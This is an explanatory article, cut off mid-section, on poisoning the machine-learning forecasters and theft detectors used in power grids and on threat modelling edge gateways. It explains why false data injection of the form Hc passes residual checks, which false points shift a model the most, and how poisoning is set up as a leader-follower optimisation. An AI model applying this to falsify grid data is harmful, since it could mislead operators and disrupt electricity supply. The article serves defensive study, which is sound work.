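# Data poisoning of learned models in smart grids: how attacks at the network edge work, and how to detect them

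## How power grids use learned models, and what poisoning means

Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting the data a machine-learning model learns from, so that the model makes errors that serve the attacker. In an electricity grid, most of this data consists of measurements, such as household consumption, substation voltages and currents, and solar farm output. Grid operators and utilities (the companies that deliver power to customers) use models trained on these measurements to forecast supply and demand, choose which customers to inspect for theft, and decide how much spare generation to hold ready. Some of these models run on small computers near the equipment, which is called edge computing.

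The best-known cyberattacks on grids acted directly on equipment, and their effects were obvious. In December 2015, intruders broke into three Ukrainian distribution companies and cut off about 225,000 customers, with some thirty substations offline for around three hours (Zhang, Liu and Wu, 2021, *Smart Grid Cyber-Physical Attack and Defense*). Poisoning instead changes what a model has learned, and the errors can continue long after the attacker has lost access, until somebody retrains the model on clean data.

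### From the meter to the control centre and back

A voltage reading at a substation starts as an electrical signal from a sensor. A remote terminal unit, a small computer in the substation, converts the signal to digital form and sends it to the SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition) system, which control-room staff use to monitor and operate the grid. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Security of Smart Grid* (Zibaeirad, Koleini and colleagues, 2024) describes two other instruments. Phasor measurement units record voltage, current and frequency at high time resolution, which helps operators catch disturbances early. Smart meters report customers' consumption and carry messages in both directions between the utility and the home.

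Many readings pass through an edge node, a small computer that processes data near the equipment. It can be a substation gateway, a data concentrator that gathers readings from many instruments, or the smart meter itself. Some edge nodes only bundle and forward readings, while others can run a model and act on its output without waiting for the control centre. Edge nodes sit in cabinets, on poles and in customers' homes, where more people can reach them than can reach a control room.

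Zhang, Liu and Wu describe two steps that readings go through at the control centre before they reach the programs that run the grid. State estimation computes the grid's voltages and angles from many noisy measurements, and bad-data detection looks for readings that disagree with the rest. The energy management system uses the cleaned result to send commands to generators, circuit breakers and the inverters that connect solar panels and batteries. The equipment responds, and the sensors measure the new condition.

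Operators also store the readings that travel along this path, and these stored readings are the important part for poisoning. ERCOT, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas, manages about 90% of the Texas electric load and archives its meter data, SCADA and phasor telemetry, and market data. Anyone who trains a model for the Texas grid will want to use that archive. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) describes much of the accumulated data as incomplete, inconsistent and hard to access. It also notes that a new model can make critical operating decisions depend on data that nobody thought sensitive, and that the security around those data may then need to change.

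### Which learned models are in service

Forecasting is the most firmly established use of learned models in power grids. The control room of Great Britain's National Energy System Operator (NESO) uses a machine-learning tool called Quartz Solar to predict solar output up to 36 hours ahead. The tool combines satellite images with weather data, and staff use its forecasts when deciding how much energy to hold in reserve, according to NESO's *How solar is providing secure, clean and affordable energy to Great Britain*. A first operational version reached the control room in December 2022. NESO's *Innovation in Action* (2026) puts the average error of the project's best national forecast at 233 megawatts, compared with 650 megawatts for the forecast it improved on. Open Climate Fix, the non-profit that built the tool, says it saves NESO £30 million a year, according to pv magazine's *AI powered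 solar forecasting helps UK grid operator reduce balancing costs* (2025).

ERCOT runs two learned forecasters of its own. One predicts how much charge the state's batteries hold, and the other predicts the demand of large flexible loads, which are consumers that can change their electricity use at short notice. Both forecast two hours, a day and a week ahead. The main forecast averages the outputs of seven kinds of model, and a neural network supplies an additional forecast for some extreme weather.

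Utilities also use learned models to detect theft, most visibly in India. According to Hindustan Times' *AI-powered smart meters help Bihar detect power thefts* (2026), Bihar's state utility analysed data from about 100,000 smart meters in one city between January 2024 and May 2025 and produced 1,249 leads. Officials say that inspectors confirmed about 44% of them, compared with about 10% for random checks and local tips, and the utility plans to extend the system across the state. The 44% figure deserves some caution, because the three categories with published counts total 274 confirmed cases out of 895 leads, or 31%, and the rate was only about 20% for meter bypass and night-time theft. In Maharashtra, the state distribution company scores customers on more than 50 technical criteria and sends inspection squads to the suspicious ones. Zee News' *AI catches power thieves in Maharashtra*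 (2026) counts 27,964 alleged thefts between June and August 2026, but this total combines the model's flags with the squads' field work, so it is weak evidence of the model's own accuracy.

Results reported from Europe are less encouraging. E.DSO (2025), the association of European distribution grid operators, reports that detecting theft from consumption patterns often succeeds less than half the time, because the methods cannot reliably tell legitimate patterns from fraudulent ones.

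*Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025), a review from Idaho National Laboratory, found that many control centres already analyse phasor data for oscillations and other disturbances, but that the use of machine learning for this was still exploratory. ERCOT lists learned oscillation detection among its possible future uses. Machine learning is further along in predicting equipment failure. Entergy, a utility in Louisiana, uses smart-meter data to find distribution transformers that are close to failing, and its system has reportedly prevented 536 outages.

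Learned models are least mature in the jobs that most directly affect security. ERCOT says machine learning could check for telemetry that does not fit its source. It is building a tool to find errors in the data behind its market prices, a task that fixed rules performed in August 2025. *Vulnerability of Machine Learning Approaches Applied in IoT-based Smart Grid* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) documents neural networks trained to perform state estimation and control voltage, but a published method is weak evidence that the method is in use on a working grid. Stewart and colleagues name commercial products for autonomous grid control but conclude that the industry is cautious about fully autonomous operation.

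This could change quickest in edge devices. The meter manufacturer Itron is adding Nvidia processors to a platform that supports more than 13 million devices in the field, so that models can run at the meter. Those 13 million devices are on the existing platform, and most of them may not be running a neural network. Stewart and colleagues list potential uses for the new hardware, including local load forecasting, voltage optimisation and fault detection.

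In most of the documented cases, a person still decides how to act on the model's output. For example, a control-room engineer buys reserve based on a solar forecast, or an inspector visits a property because the model gave it a high score.

### Training, inference and learning on the job

Training means adjusting a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its outputs match a set of known examples as closely as possible. For a load forecaster, an example might pair one day's weather and consumption with the next day's consumption. The usual method is to define a loss, a single score for how wrong the model is over all the examples, and search for the parameters that minimize it. Inference means using the trained model to make a forecast from new readings, without changing its parameters.

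A model can produce new forecasts often without learning from new data. ERCOT's forecasts refresh every hour and Quartz Solar's every minute, but a new forecast requires only inference, which doesn't change the model's parameters. A defender needs to know whether and how often the parameters change, because that determines how soon a false reading can affect the model.

An online learner keeps updating its parameters as new data arrive. It typically trains on a stretch of recent readings, called the training window, and drops the oldest readings as new ones come in. This helps the model keep up with a grid where new solar farms, data centres and electric cars keep shifting the patterns, and ERCOT's engineers expect to tune their models continuously for this reason. However, it also lets an attacker poison the model without breaking into a historical archive, by altering today's readings,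 provided that the learner keeps them.

Federated learning spreads the training over many devices. Each meter or substation gateway computes an update to a shared model from its own data and sends only the update to a server. The server combines the updates, in the simplest scheme by averaging them. Keeping the raw readings on the devices protects customers' privacy, but it also prevents the people running the server from inspecting the readings behind a suspicious update.

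### State estimation, and the false readings that pass its test

Long before machine learning, grid engineers had a way to catch bad readings. A grid has more meters than it strictly needs, so the readings must agree with one another and with the physics of the network. State estimation exploits this. In its simplified linear form, which engineers call the DC model, it rests on one equation:

z = Hx + e

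Here z is the list of m measurements, and x is the list of n unknown quantities that describe the state of the grid, mainly voltage angles. The matrix H expresses how each measurement depends on the state, and engineers derive it from the layout of the network and the electrical properties of its lines. The last term, e, is measurement error. The estimator picks the state that fits the measurements best, giving more weight to more precise meters:

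x̂ = (HᵀWH)⁻¹HᵀWz

where W is a diagonal matrix that holds those weights. Next comes the check. A residual is the difference between a measured value and the value a model predicts for it, so the residuals here form the list z − Hx̂. If the overall size of that list, ‖z − Hx̂‖, exceeds a threshold τ, the program reports bad data. Engineers choose τ with the help of a chi-squared distribution with m − n degrees of freedom, so that ordinary meter noise sets off the alarm only with some small probability that they have picked in advance.

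Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that a whole family of false readings passes this check. Suppose that an attacker adds a list of errors a to the true readings, and that a has the form Hc for some list of numbers c. The estimator then arrives at x̂ + c instead of x̂, and the new residuals are

(z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂

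which are exactly the old ones. If the honest readings passed, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

A two-meter example shows why. Two equally accurate meters measure the same quantity, whose true value is 10. Both read 10, the best estimate is their average, and both residuals are zero. If an attacker changes one reading to 12, the estimate becomes 11 and the residuals become +1 and −1, which reveals the disagreement. If the attacker changes both readings to 12, the estimate becomes 12 and the residuals are zero again. In the notation above, H is a column of two ones, c is 2, and a is the pair (2, 2). The same attack works when the readings are noisy. Unaltered readings of 9.9 and 10.1 leave residuals of −0.1 and +0.1, and so do altered readings of 11.9 and 12.1. The test measures only whether the readings agree with each other, not whether they are correct.

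In the 2009 simulations on a standard test network with 300 nodes and 1,122 meters, altering ten meters was enough in most cases to plant a chosen error in one chosen state variable. In the longer journal version, Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011) proved that an undetectable error always exists once the attacker controls more than m − n meters, where m is the number of meters and n is the number of unknowns. With two meters and one unknown, the attacker needs both meters, as in the example.

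They also described obstacles to the attack. The attacker must know the current layout of the network, which changes with maintenance and outages and is normally available only to the control centre. The attacker must also reach the right meters, many of which are inside protected substations. The DC model loses accuracy on large grids, and an experienced operator may notice something wrong. Later work has relaxed some of these conditions. By 2010, other researchers had extended the attack to the more accurate nonlinear model, in a version that required less knowledge of the system. *Adversarial Machine Learning in Industrial IoT* (Alsaidlani, Rashid and Aljabri, 2026), a review of 50 experimental studies, describes neural networks that learn the normal patterns of smart-grid data and generate false readings to match them. This method requires no inside knowledge of the detector, but it does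 require knowledge of how the grid's data behave and a good deal of computing power.

### Four attacks that are easy to confuse

Liu and colleagues described false data injection, which means altering live measurements so that a grid operator or program acts on false information. Neither the attacker nor the target needs to use machine learning. Their attack worked against a program that consisted of a weighted least-squares fit followed by a threshold test.

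Evasion is altering the input of a trained model so that it errs, without changing the model. For example, a customer might shape the readings from a tampered meter so that the theft detector scores them as honest. This is also false data injection, because that term refers to altering live measurements, while evasion refers to making a trained model err.

Poisoning happens earlier than evasion, in the data used for training. Zhang and colleagues (the 2023 review) distinguish three methods: the attacker corrupts readings while the utility is collecting them, flips the labels that mark examples as, say, theft or honest use, or breaks into the server that stores the training set. When an evasion attack stops, the model works properly again because nothing in it has changed, but a poisoned model still makes errors even on genuine readings.

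Poisoning can give a model a backdoor. The model behaves normally until its input contains a pattern the attacker chose, and then it gives the answer the attacker wanted. Backdoors are hard to find by ordinary testing because the model performs normally on test data that lacks the pattern.

Older papers on power systems confusingly call one form of false data injection "topology poisoning". The attacker falsifies the reported status of switches and breakers, usually along with matching measurements, so that the control centre works with the wrong map of the network and therefore the wrong H. The attack does not corrupt any training data, and there may be no learned model at all.

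### How false live data become poisoned training data

Live data become training data once someone saves them and trains a model on them. Alsaidlani and colleagues say this is the only point where false data injection and poisoning overlap, and they call the combination under-explored.

The two meters that both read 12 when the truth is 10 pass the residual test, so their false readings enter the archive looking like verified data. Suppose a forecaster trains each day on the last 30 days of readings and, for simplicity, predicts their average. If the attacker falsified three of the 30 days, the poisoning rate (the share of the training data that the attacker has altered or added) is 10%, and the forecast is 10.2. With 15 false days, the forecast is 11. When the attacker stops, the live readings and the state estimate are correct again, but the forecast stays too high until the last false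 reading leaves the window almost a month later. Real forecasters are far more complicated, and how far a given amount of false data moves them depends on the model and on how the attacker chooses the data.

The effect can be worse for a learned detector of false data if its baseline for normal readings comes from the same window. As its prediction drifts from 10 towards 12, a false reading of 12 leaves a smaller residual and a correct reading of 10 leaves a larger one.

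Electricity theft can poison a model in the same way, without any expertise in machine learning. A customer who tampers with a meter to pay less sends the utility false live data. If the utility later labels that customer's history as honest and trains a theft detector on it, the detector learns to treat a thief's readings as normal. These labels are hard to get right. E.DSO notes that smart meters have removed the routine visits that used to expose tampering. Even when an inspector follows up a lead, failing to confirm theft does not prove that the customer was honest.

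An attacker's false data only has to go undetected until the next training run. ERCOT found that most anomalies in its market prices came from erroneous input to the program that dispatches generators, and that some problems could go unnoticed for more than six months. These were mistakes, not attacks, but a model retrained monthly on such data would have learned from them six times before anyone noticed. It may be even harder to find out afterwards which readings a model learned from. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, let alone why it acted as it did.

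## Finding who can alter the training data at the edge

An attacker can poison a model only by getting false data into its training set, so defenders begin by working out who could do that. They record the answer in a threat model, a short document that sets out who might attack a system and what those attackers want, know and can change.

### How to write the threat model

A utility can write a threat model for its learned models in five steps:

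1. List every model that learns, including those that vendors train or that came inside purchased equipment, and note how often each one retrains.
2. Trace each model's training data back to its source, including weather feeds, labels and any step where a person or program fills in missing values.
3. Mark every point on that path where someone could add, change or delete data.
4. State what the attacker wants and how much they know about the model.
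5. State how much the attacker can change: how many devices, what share of the training data, by how much and for how long.

The people who can alter the training data are often outside the utility. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Intention*, point out that consumers and outside vendors increasingly run the solar panels, batteries and other small resources whose output utilities need to forecast. They assume that a separate vendor manages each data stream or forecasting model and has no access to the others' data. If so, a utility that takes data from six vendors depends on the security of six companies, although a breach at one would let an attacker alter only part of the training data.

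Besides the readings, the threat model should cover the labels (the correct answers used in training), the training code and the model's parameters, all of which NIST (2025), the US standards agency, lists as things an attacker might control. A load forecaster's label for 6 p.m. is the reading that arrives at 6 p.m., so anyone who can alter the readings can also alter the labels. If a theft detector gets its labels from inspectors' findings, the threat model needs a separate entry for the database that holds those findings.

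Attackers' goals can be hard to classify. NIST separates availability attacks, which make a model worse in general, from integrity attacks, which cause particular errors that the attacker wants. *Research on Data Poisoning Attack against Smart Grid Cyber–Physical System* (Zhu, Wen and colleagues, 2023) tested poisoning on small embedded computers like those at the edge of a grid. The paper calls its goal an integrity attack, but its method maximizes the model's overall error, which NIST would class as an availability attack. A measurable goal, such as "the forecast for weekday evenings is 10% too low", is more useful than either label.

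Attackers are also classified by what they know. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its training data. A black-box attacker knows almost nothing about how the model works, but may be able to send it inputs and see the outputs. A grey-box attacker falls somewhere in between. In the 2023 experiments by Zhu and colleagues, the attacker knew the learning algorithm and could read the samples in the device's memory, but did not know the model's parameters. The 2026 attack by Chen and colleagues requires less knowledge, because the attacker knows nothing about the model's design but can insert false training data and observe the inputs and outputs of both the forecaster and the program that acts on its forecasts.

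Some of this knowledge may be easy to get. *Cyber Resilience Assessment of Unbalanced Distribution System Restoration* (2025) notes that load forecasting increasingly runs on cloud platforms, where an attacker can query the model without breaking into the utility's network. Alsaidlani and colleagues point out that some attacks depend on detailed access to the model. Even so, relying on keeping the model secret would be unwise. A grey-box attacker who knows the type of model and can see recent readings is a sensible starting assumption.

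### Applying it to one neighbourhood gateway

For example, a gateway in a street cabinet might serve 200 homes. Every 15 minutes it collects a reading from each home's meter and adds up the readings. The total averages 100 kilowatts. Each night the gateway retrains a small model on the last seven days of totals and the matching temperatures from a weather service, then uses it to forecast the next day's load. The utility uses the forecast to decide when to charge a battery on the same street.

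Following the data back from the model gives at least six places where someone could write:

| Where | Who might have access | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| A household meter | The customer, or someone the customer pays | One home's readings, about 0.5% of the total |
| The link from the meters to the gateway | Someone able to alter messages on the way | Readings from some or all of the homes |
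| The gateway | Technicians, the manufacturer, anyone who gets into the cabinet or its network | Any stored total, and the model itself |
| The weather feed | The weather company, or an intruder in its systems | Temperatures for every gateway that uses the feed |
| The program that fills gaps | Utility staff or a software supplier | The values for missing periods |
| The server that manages the gateways | Utility staff, contractors, or an intruder | Software and settings on every gateway |

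This list should include customers, even though most are honest. *PrivEdge*, a proposed system for detecting electricity theft on edge nodes, assumes that some customers will tamper with their readings or local training data, and that the utility cannot fully trust meters or gateways.

The size of the change matters as much as the poisoning rate. A customer who reports only half of their consumption for a week affects all 672 totals in the training window. The poisoning rate, counted by readings, is 100%, but each total falls by only about 0.25%. Someone who falsifies the gateway's new totals for one day alters only 96 of them, but can change them by any amount that passes the utility's checks. An intruder who can also rewrite the stored totals could alter all 672 at once.

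An entry for the gateway might describe an intruder who can falsify new totals for one day but cannot rewrite stored ones, and so can alter 96 of the 672 totals in the training data. The intruder wants the forecast of the evening peak to be 10% too low, so that the battery is not full when the street needs it. They can read the stored totals and know that the model is a regression trained on the last week, but don't know its parameters. The dishonest customer needs a separate entry, because they want a smaller bill, know nothing about the model and control only one meter. This second attacker is much weaker but probably far more common.

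### What gets worse when training moves to the edge

A utility may own thousands of these easily reached cabinets, and the devices inside them vary. The survey of attacks and defences *Federated Learning in Edge Computing* (Alhawas and Rassam, 2026) describes edge devices and their communication links as unevenly protected, with mixed hardware and software and unreliable connections. A utility can therefore secure most of its gateways well and still have some old ones that an intruder can get into.

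Edge hardware also limits the defences. Alhawas and Rassam note that devices with little processing power, memory and energy have difficulty running heavy cryptography or statistical checks. The boards that Zhu and colleagues used in 2023 had a 1.2 gigahertz processor and 256 megabytes of memory, about a sixtieth of the memory in a 16-gigabyte laptop. A board like this could still keep three years of 15-minute totals for one neighbourhood for comparison, because they take up less than a megabyte. It would have difficulty running defences that train and compare dozens of models every night.

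Automatic retraining removes the person who might have noticed a problem. A utility with 5,000 gateways that each retrain nightly gets 5,000 new models a day, and nobody will check them individually. *Online AutoML* (2026), a study of poisoning in networks of small connected devices, cites earlier survey work which found that edge systems learning from live data are especially vulnerable because they have no offline validation step. NIST describes the same weakness in models that detect attacks on industrial equipment. Operators often retrain these detectors on recent operating data because the plant's normal behaviour drifts. During training, an attacker can feed in signals like those a later attack will produce, so that the detector learns to treat them as normal.

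A gateway that receives data only from its own 200 homes also can't compare their load with that of other neighbourhoods. If load rises by 15% during a heatwave, it will probably rise in the surrounding neighbourhoods too, and staff at a control centre can compare them to see that the change is real. Without that comparison, the gateway may accept a false rise or reject a true one.

### What a short training window does

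Suppose someone falsifies one full day of the gateway's totals. A day contains 96 fifteen-minute readings and the one-week training window contains 672, so the poisoning rate is 14%. If the gateway trained on a three-year archive of 105,120 readings instead, the rate would be 0.09%. If every false reading were 20% too high, the average of the training data would rise by 2.9% in the one-week window but by only 0.02% in the archive.

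| | One-week window | Three-year archive |
|---|---|---|
| Total readings | 672 | 105,120 |
| Poisoning rate after one false day | 14% | 0.09% |
| False data needed to reach 5% | 8.4 hours | 55 days |
| False data needed to reach 20% | 34 hours | 219 days |
| Time until a false reading drops out | 7 days | 3 years |

These figures cast doubt on a common research assumption. Zhu and colleagues tested poisoning rates from 5% to 20%, and explained that earlier work rarely went higher because an attacker can usually control only a small part of the training data. This is reasonable for a large archive that grows slowly. For the gateway, two days of false readings are enough to reach 29%. (An intruder who can rewrite stored readings doesn't have to wait for new ones, so a long history is safer only if the utility protects the stored copy.)

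The short window also helps the defender, because the last false reading drops out seven days after the attacker stops. To keep the poisoning rate at 14%, the attacker has to falsify another day every week, which gives the defender another chance to catch them each time. In the archive, a false reading stays for three years unless somebody finds it.

This benefit depends on how the gateway retrains its model. If it fits the model from scratch each night, the false readings have no direct effect once they leave the window. Many online learners instead start from yesterday's parameters and adjust them a little, so the effect can fade more slowly. The false readings can also affect another model later if the gateway sends its totals to a central archive and that model trains on them.

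A utility could lengthen the window, but the model would then adapt more slowly to changes in the neighbourhood's consumption. The window also can't be too short. The 2023 experiments replayed 9,568 records from a gas-fired power plant as if they were live data, and the model was unstable even on clean data when the window held fewer than about 285 samples. That number applies to one simple model and one plant, so a neighbourhood forecaster would need its own test.

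### What gets better

Edge computing also makes some checks easier, because the gateway is close to the equipment and can compare measurements of the same electricity. A separate meter on the neighbourhood's transformer measures the power flowing to all 200 homes, which should equal the sum of the household readings plus losses in the wires. If someone adds 20% to the household readings but can't reach the transformer meter, the two totals will disagree by about 20 kilowatts.

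The check is weaker against small changes. If ten of the 200 customers report half their consumption, the gap is about 2.5 kilowatts, which could be mistaken for ordinary losses and meter error. The check also fails against someone who controls the gateway, because that person can alter both measurements after they arrive. The utility gets more protection if the transformer meter reports to the control centre by a separate route.

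Local training can also limit the damage. If each gateway trains only on its own neighbourhood's data, poisoning one gateway affects one forecast and one battery, whereas poisoning a central forecaster could affect the whole region. Federated learning gives up part of this advantage, because a malicious device can influence the model that all the others use.

Even without shared training, gateways may depend on the same software supplier, management server or cloud account. Grid batteries already have this problem. According to Help Net Security's *A battery storage cyberattack would look exactly like a badly tuned controller*, an attacker would need to control about 1,500 batteries in Texas or 400 in Great Britain to cause large-scale disruption, but far fewer cloud platforms control them. Several of these platforms dispatch hundreds of megawatts at sites owned by different companies. The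 battery counts and the article's estimates of how easily an attacker could break in come from a security firm's model and depend heavily on its assumptions. But the concentration of control matters for a threat model whatever the odds of a break-in. If one login can change the settings of 300 devices, the threat model should treat those devices as one write point.

### What recent attacks show about access

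On 29 December 2025, attackers damaged control and communication equipment at 30 or more Polish wind and solar farms, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* that CERT Polska, Poland's computer emergency response team, published a month later. The attackers hit the unmanned substations that connect the farms to the grid. The farms kept generating, but distribution operators lost contact with them and could no longer control them remotely. In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally attributed the attack to Russia's Federal Security Service, according to SC Media's *UK and EU attribute Poland power grid attack to Russia’s FSB* (2026).

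The damaged equipment included remote terminal units, which supply the readings that operators monitor and store. The attack therefore shows that a capable group can reach the source of a grid's data at dozens of sites on the same day. CERT Polska concluded that the attackers' access put generation at risk of disruption. Someone with this access could probably also falsify readings, but there is no evidence that these attackers tried. The Hacker News' *Russian ELECTRUM Tied to December 2025 Cyber Attack on Polish Power Grid* (2026) reports that the security company Dragos could not tell whether the attackers had tried to send operating commands or had only wanted to cut communications.

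The same campaign hit a large heat and power plant, where signs of intrusion went back to March 2025. CERT Polska could not confirm that the same group was responsible for both the early activity and the December attack. If one group had access throughout, it had about nine months, long enough to contaminate a quarter of a three-year archive. The low poisoning rate from a single false day therefore understates what an intruder with long access could do.

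The Polish case also supports the idea that damage at the edge can stay there. CERT Polska found that losing all 30 farms would not have destabilized the national grid at the time. It also explained that Polish distribution operators usually require farms to communicate with them over simple serial links, which make it harder for an intruder at a farm to reach the operator's network.

A later discovery weakens that idea. CERT Polska's *Follow-Up Report of the December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* (2026) describes an attack on a second, smaller heat and power plant, which serves 50,000 residents. The attackers shut down a steam turbine and the plant's water treatment system, but residents kept their heating. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Russian-Linked Hackers Accessed Polish Power Plant OT Network Through Private APN*, they had started at a wind farm and reached the plant through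 a private network managed by a distribution operator. The network's settings allowed any device to communicate with any other. CERT Polska found that this arrangement was common in Poland and believes that it is widespread in other countries. The threat model's list of who and what might reach a gateway should therefore include the other devices on its network.

Attackers have also targeted small sites and devices elsewhere. In July 2026, a cyberattack took a small British generator offline for four days, with no noticeable effect on the national supply, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected Iran-linked attack knocked UK power plant offline for days* (2026). In the United States, court records describe a years-long, China-backed campaign that used compromised internet-connected devices against targets including power companies, according to Jones's *Federal authorities disrupt China-backed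 hacking operation targeting US critical infrastructure* (2026). No one has reported that either case involved altered training data, but both suggest that a device or site is not safe just because it is small.

An attack can also damage training data without falsifying any meter readings. In April 2025, Nova Scotia Power in Canada detected a breach that cut it off from its customers' smart meters. The meters kept recording correctly, a manager told CP24 (2025), but the company sent out meter readers and estimated many of the remaining bills. At one stage it was estimating about half of them, according to Global News. In March 2026, Nova Scotia Power (2026) told the provincial regulator that 84.6% of customers had received a bill based on a true reading in January, and that staff were still filling gaps in the data for one of its planning models.

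If the utility later trains a forecaster on billing records from 2025, the model will learn partly from the utility's own estimates. These estimates make poisoning harder to find, although they are not poisoning themselves, because nobody falsified them to mislead a model. A defender who compares a suspicious month with the same month in 2025 may be comparing it with an estimate. Records should therefore mark estimated values, and the threat model should include whoever produces them.

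### Has anyone poisoned a grid model?

As of December 2026, there is no publicly documented case of an attacker poisoning a learned model in use on a power grid. The nearest candidate is a 2018 incident involving a load-forecasting provider, which *A Self-scaled Approximate ℓ0 Regularization Robust Model for Outlier Detection* (2025) mentions as a reason to worry about cyberattacks. But a break-in at a forecasting company does not show that anyone altered its training data.

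NIST describes three real cases of data poisoning in other fields. In 2016, Twitter users corrupted Microsoft's chatbot Tay in less than 24 hours. At about the same time, spammers sent millions of emails to Gmail to try to retrain its spam filter. Attackers also submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-checking service VirusTotal so that it would misclassify that ransomware family. In all three cases, the model kept learning from data that outsiders could supply. A gateway that retrains every night on customers' meter readings has the same weakness, although sending false readings from thousands of meters is harder than sending millions of emails.

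The lack of known grid cases could mean that attacks are rare. NIST considers poisoning difficult in practice because the attacker needs some control over the training process. Most grid models also still provide recommendations for a person to act on, and an attacker who wants to cause a blackout may prefer to attack the equipment directly, as the attackers did in Poland.

Poisoning could also have gone unnoticed, because bad forecasts can come from a poisoned forecaster or from a clean one in unusual weather. The evidence may be missing too. After the 2025 attack, CERT Polska could not recover complete logs from any of the compromised network devices at the wind and solar farms, because the attackers had erased them. An expert panel needed eleven months to establish that Spain's April 2025 blackout was not a cyberattack, and the power plants that disconnected first had no recordings to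 give the investigators, according to Help Net Security. If the records of a national blackout are this incomplete, a gateway that under-forecasts the evening peak for a week is unlikely to be investigated.

Some accidental poisoning by electricity thieves has probably occurred, but nobody appears to have measured how much.

A utility can at least make a future case possible to investigate by keeping copies of the gateway's training data. If the gateway sent its training window to a separate server each night before retraining, and an intruder at the gateway could not alter the stored copies, investigators could later see which readings each model had learned from. Each copy would be small, since the window's 672 totals take up about five kilobytes.

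## How poisoned readings change a model

Training finds the parameters that give the lowest total error over the training data. False readings add to that total just as genuine ones do, so the trained model is a compromise between the two. How far the false readings shift the model depends on how many there are and on where they fall in the data, which can matter more.

### Two false points among ten

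Take a forecaster with a single parameter, w, that predicts load y from one input x by the rule y = wx. Both quantities run from 0 to 1. The training data are eight honest readings with x = 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.8, and in each of them y equals x. The w that minimizes the squared error is

w = Σxy / Σx²

where Σ means adding up over all the readings. Here both sums are 2.04, so w = 1 and the model fits perfectly.

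Suppose someone adds two false readings with x = 1 and y = 0, which makes the poisoning rate 20%. These readings add nothing to the top sum and 2 to the bottom one, so w falls to 2.04/4.04, or 0.505. The forecast at x = 0.8 falls from 0.80 to about 0.40. If the two false readings have x = 0.1 and y = 0 instead, w falls only to 2.04/2.06, or 0.990. At the same poisoning rate, the first attack moves w 51 times as far as the second.

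The difference comes from leverage, the pull a reading has on a fitted line because of its input value. In this model, each false reading pulls on w in proportion to its distance from the honest line multiplied by x. That product is −1 × 1 = −1 for a reading at (1, 0) and −0.1 × 0.1 = −0.01 for a reading at (0.1, 0). A large error in y therefore has little effect on w when x is small. Two false readings at (0.1, 1) each miss the honest line by 0.9, almost as much as the pair at (1, 0), but they raise w only to 1.087.

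Most regression models also include a constant term, which makes leverage depend on how far a reading's inputs are from their average. For the neighbourhood gateway described earlier, a false total in an unusually hot or cold hour can change the model more than an error of the same size in mild weather. A simple range check may miss the false total, because the temperature and the load can each be within normal limits even when the combination is unusual.

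High-leverage readings also reduce their own residuals by pulling the fitted line toward them. The false readings at (1, 0) are 1 away from the honest line but only 0.505 away from the poisoned one. The honest reading at x = 0.8 now has a residual of 0.396, although the attacker did not alter it. This complicates trimming, a remedy that discards the readings a model fits worst.

### One optimisation inside another

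Two false readings at (1, 0) are the strongest attack in this example. Because x and y must be between 0 and 1, two added readings can't reduce the top sum below 2.04 or raise the bottom sum above 4.04, so w can't fall below 0.505. An attacker trying to raise w could get it no higher than about 1.20.

Most real models have many parameters, and finding the best attack on them is much harder. Jagielski, Oprea and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating Machine Learning*, made the first systematic study of poisoning in linear regression. They wrote the attacker's task as two linked problems, a form that earlier researchers had used for attacks on classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories):

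choose D_p to maximize W(D′, θ*)

where θ* is the θ that minimizes L(D_tr ∪ D_p, θ)

The second line describes ordinary training. D_tr is the honest training data, D_p is the false data, and ∪ combines them into one set. θ stands for the model's parameters (just w in the example), and L is the training loss. The utility's program searches for the parameters that minimize L, and θ* is the result.

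In the first line, the attacker chooses the D_p that maximizes W, the model's error on D′ after training, within limits on how many readings they can falsify and what values those readings can take. D′ is clean data that the attacker uses to measure the damage. In the example, W is the mean squared error on the eight honest readings. It is zero before the attack, 0.0625 with the false readings at (1, 0), and only 0.000024 with them at (0.1, 0).

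*Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (Guedes-Ayala, Schewe and colleagues, 2025) describes the attacker as a leader and the learning program as a follower. The attacker moves first, choosing a move by predicting how the program will respond. Training the model more thoroughly doesn't help, because it only fits the model more closely to the poisoned data.

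The same formula covers attacks with a narrower goal. An attacker who only wants the evening forecast to be wrong can measure W on evening readings alone. Zhang and colleagues use the formula for grid models too, but stress that power data add constraints. False readings may have to obey the physics of the network and get past the utility's existing detectors, and the two lines above include neither condition.

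### Changing labels, features or whole readings

In the example, x is a feature, meaning an input to the model, and y is the label. Zhu and colleagues distinguish attacks that alter only labels, only features, or both. Suppose that the attacker can't add readings to the example but can alter two of the eight honest ones:

| What the attacker can alter | Most damaging choice | Resulting w |
|---|---|---|
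| Labels only | Set y to 0 where x is 0.7 and 0.8 | 0.446 |
| Features only | Set x to 1 where y is 0.1 and 0.2 | 0.574 |
| Both | Replace the readings at 0.7 and 0.8 with two at (1, 0) | 0.313 |

Altering both readings does the most damage. It does more than adding two false readings did, partly because the poisoning rate is now 25% and because two of the most influential honest readings are gone.

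Zhu and colleagues judge that altering features is more effective than altering labels alone. In the example, altering labels is more effective, so this is not a general rule. Much of the evidence they cite comes from classifiers, where an attacker can only switch a label from one category to another, whereas in regression the attacker can set a label to any value in the permitted range.

Jagielski and colleagues let the attacker choose both the features and the labels. On house-price data, their best attack produced 6.83 times the error of an older method that altered only features. Altering the labels can't account for all of that increase, because the new attack also measured its damage on different data. When they varied only what the attacker could alter, the error barely changed.

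These categories are less clear-cut for a grid forecaster. If the gateway's model uses yesterday's load to predict today's, the total for 6 p.m. on Tuesday is the label in Tuesday's training example and a feature in Wednesday's, so one false reading corrupts both. Each day also has exactly 96 readings, so an attacker can't easily add more. Falsifying a gateway's data therefore usually means replacing honest readings, as in the last row of the table.

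### Why the best attack is costly and a good one is cheap

Finding the best D_p by trying every possibility requires retraining the model for each one. If x and y can each take 101 values from 0 to 1, a single false reading has 10,201 possible positions. Two false readings have about 52 million possible combinations, and ten have more than 10³³.
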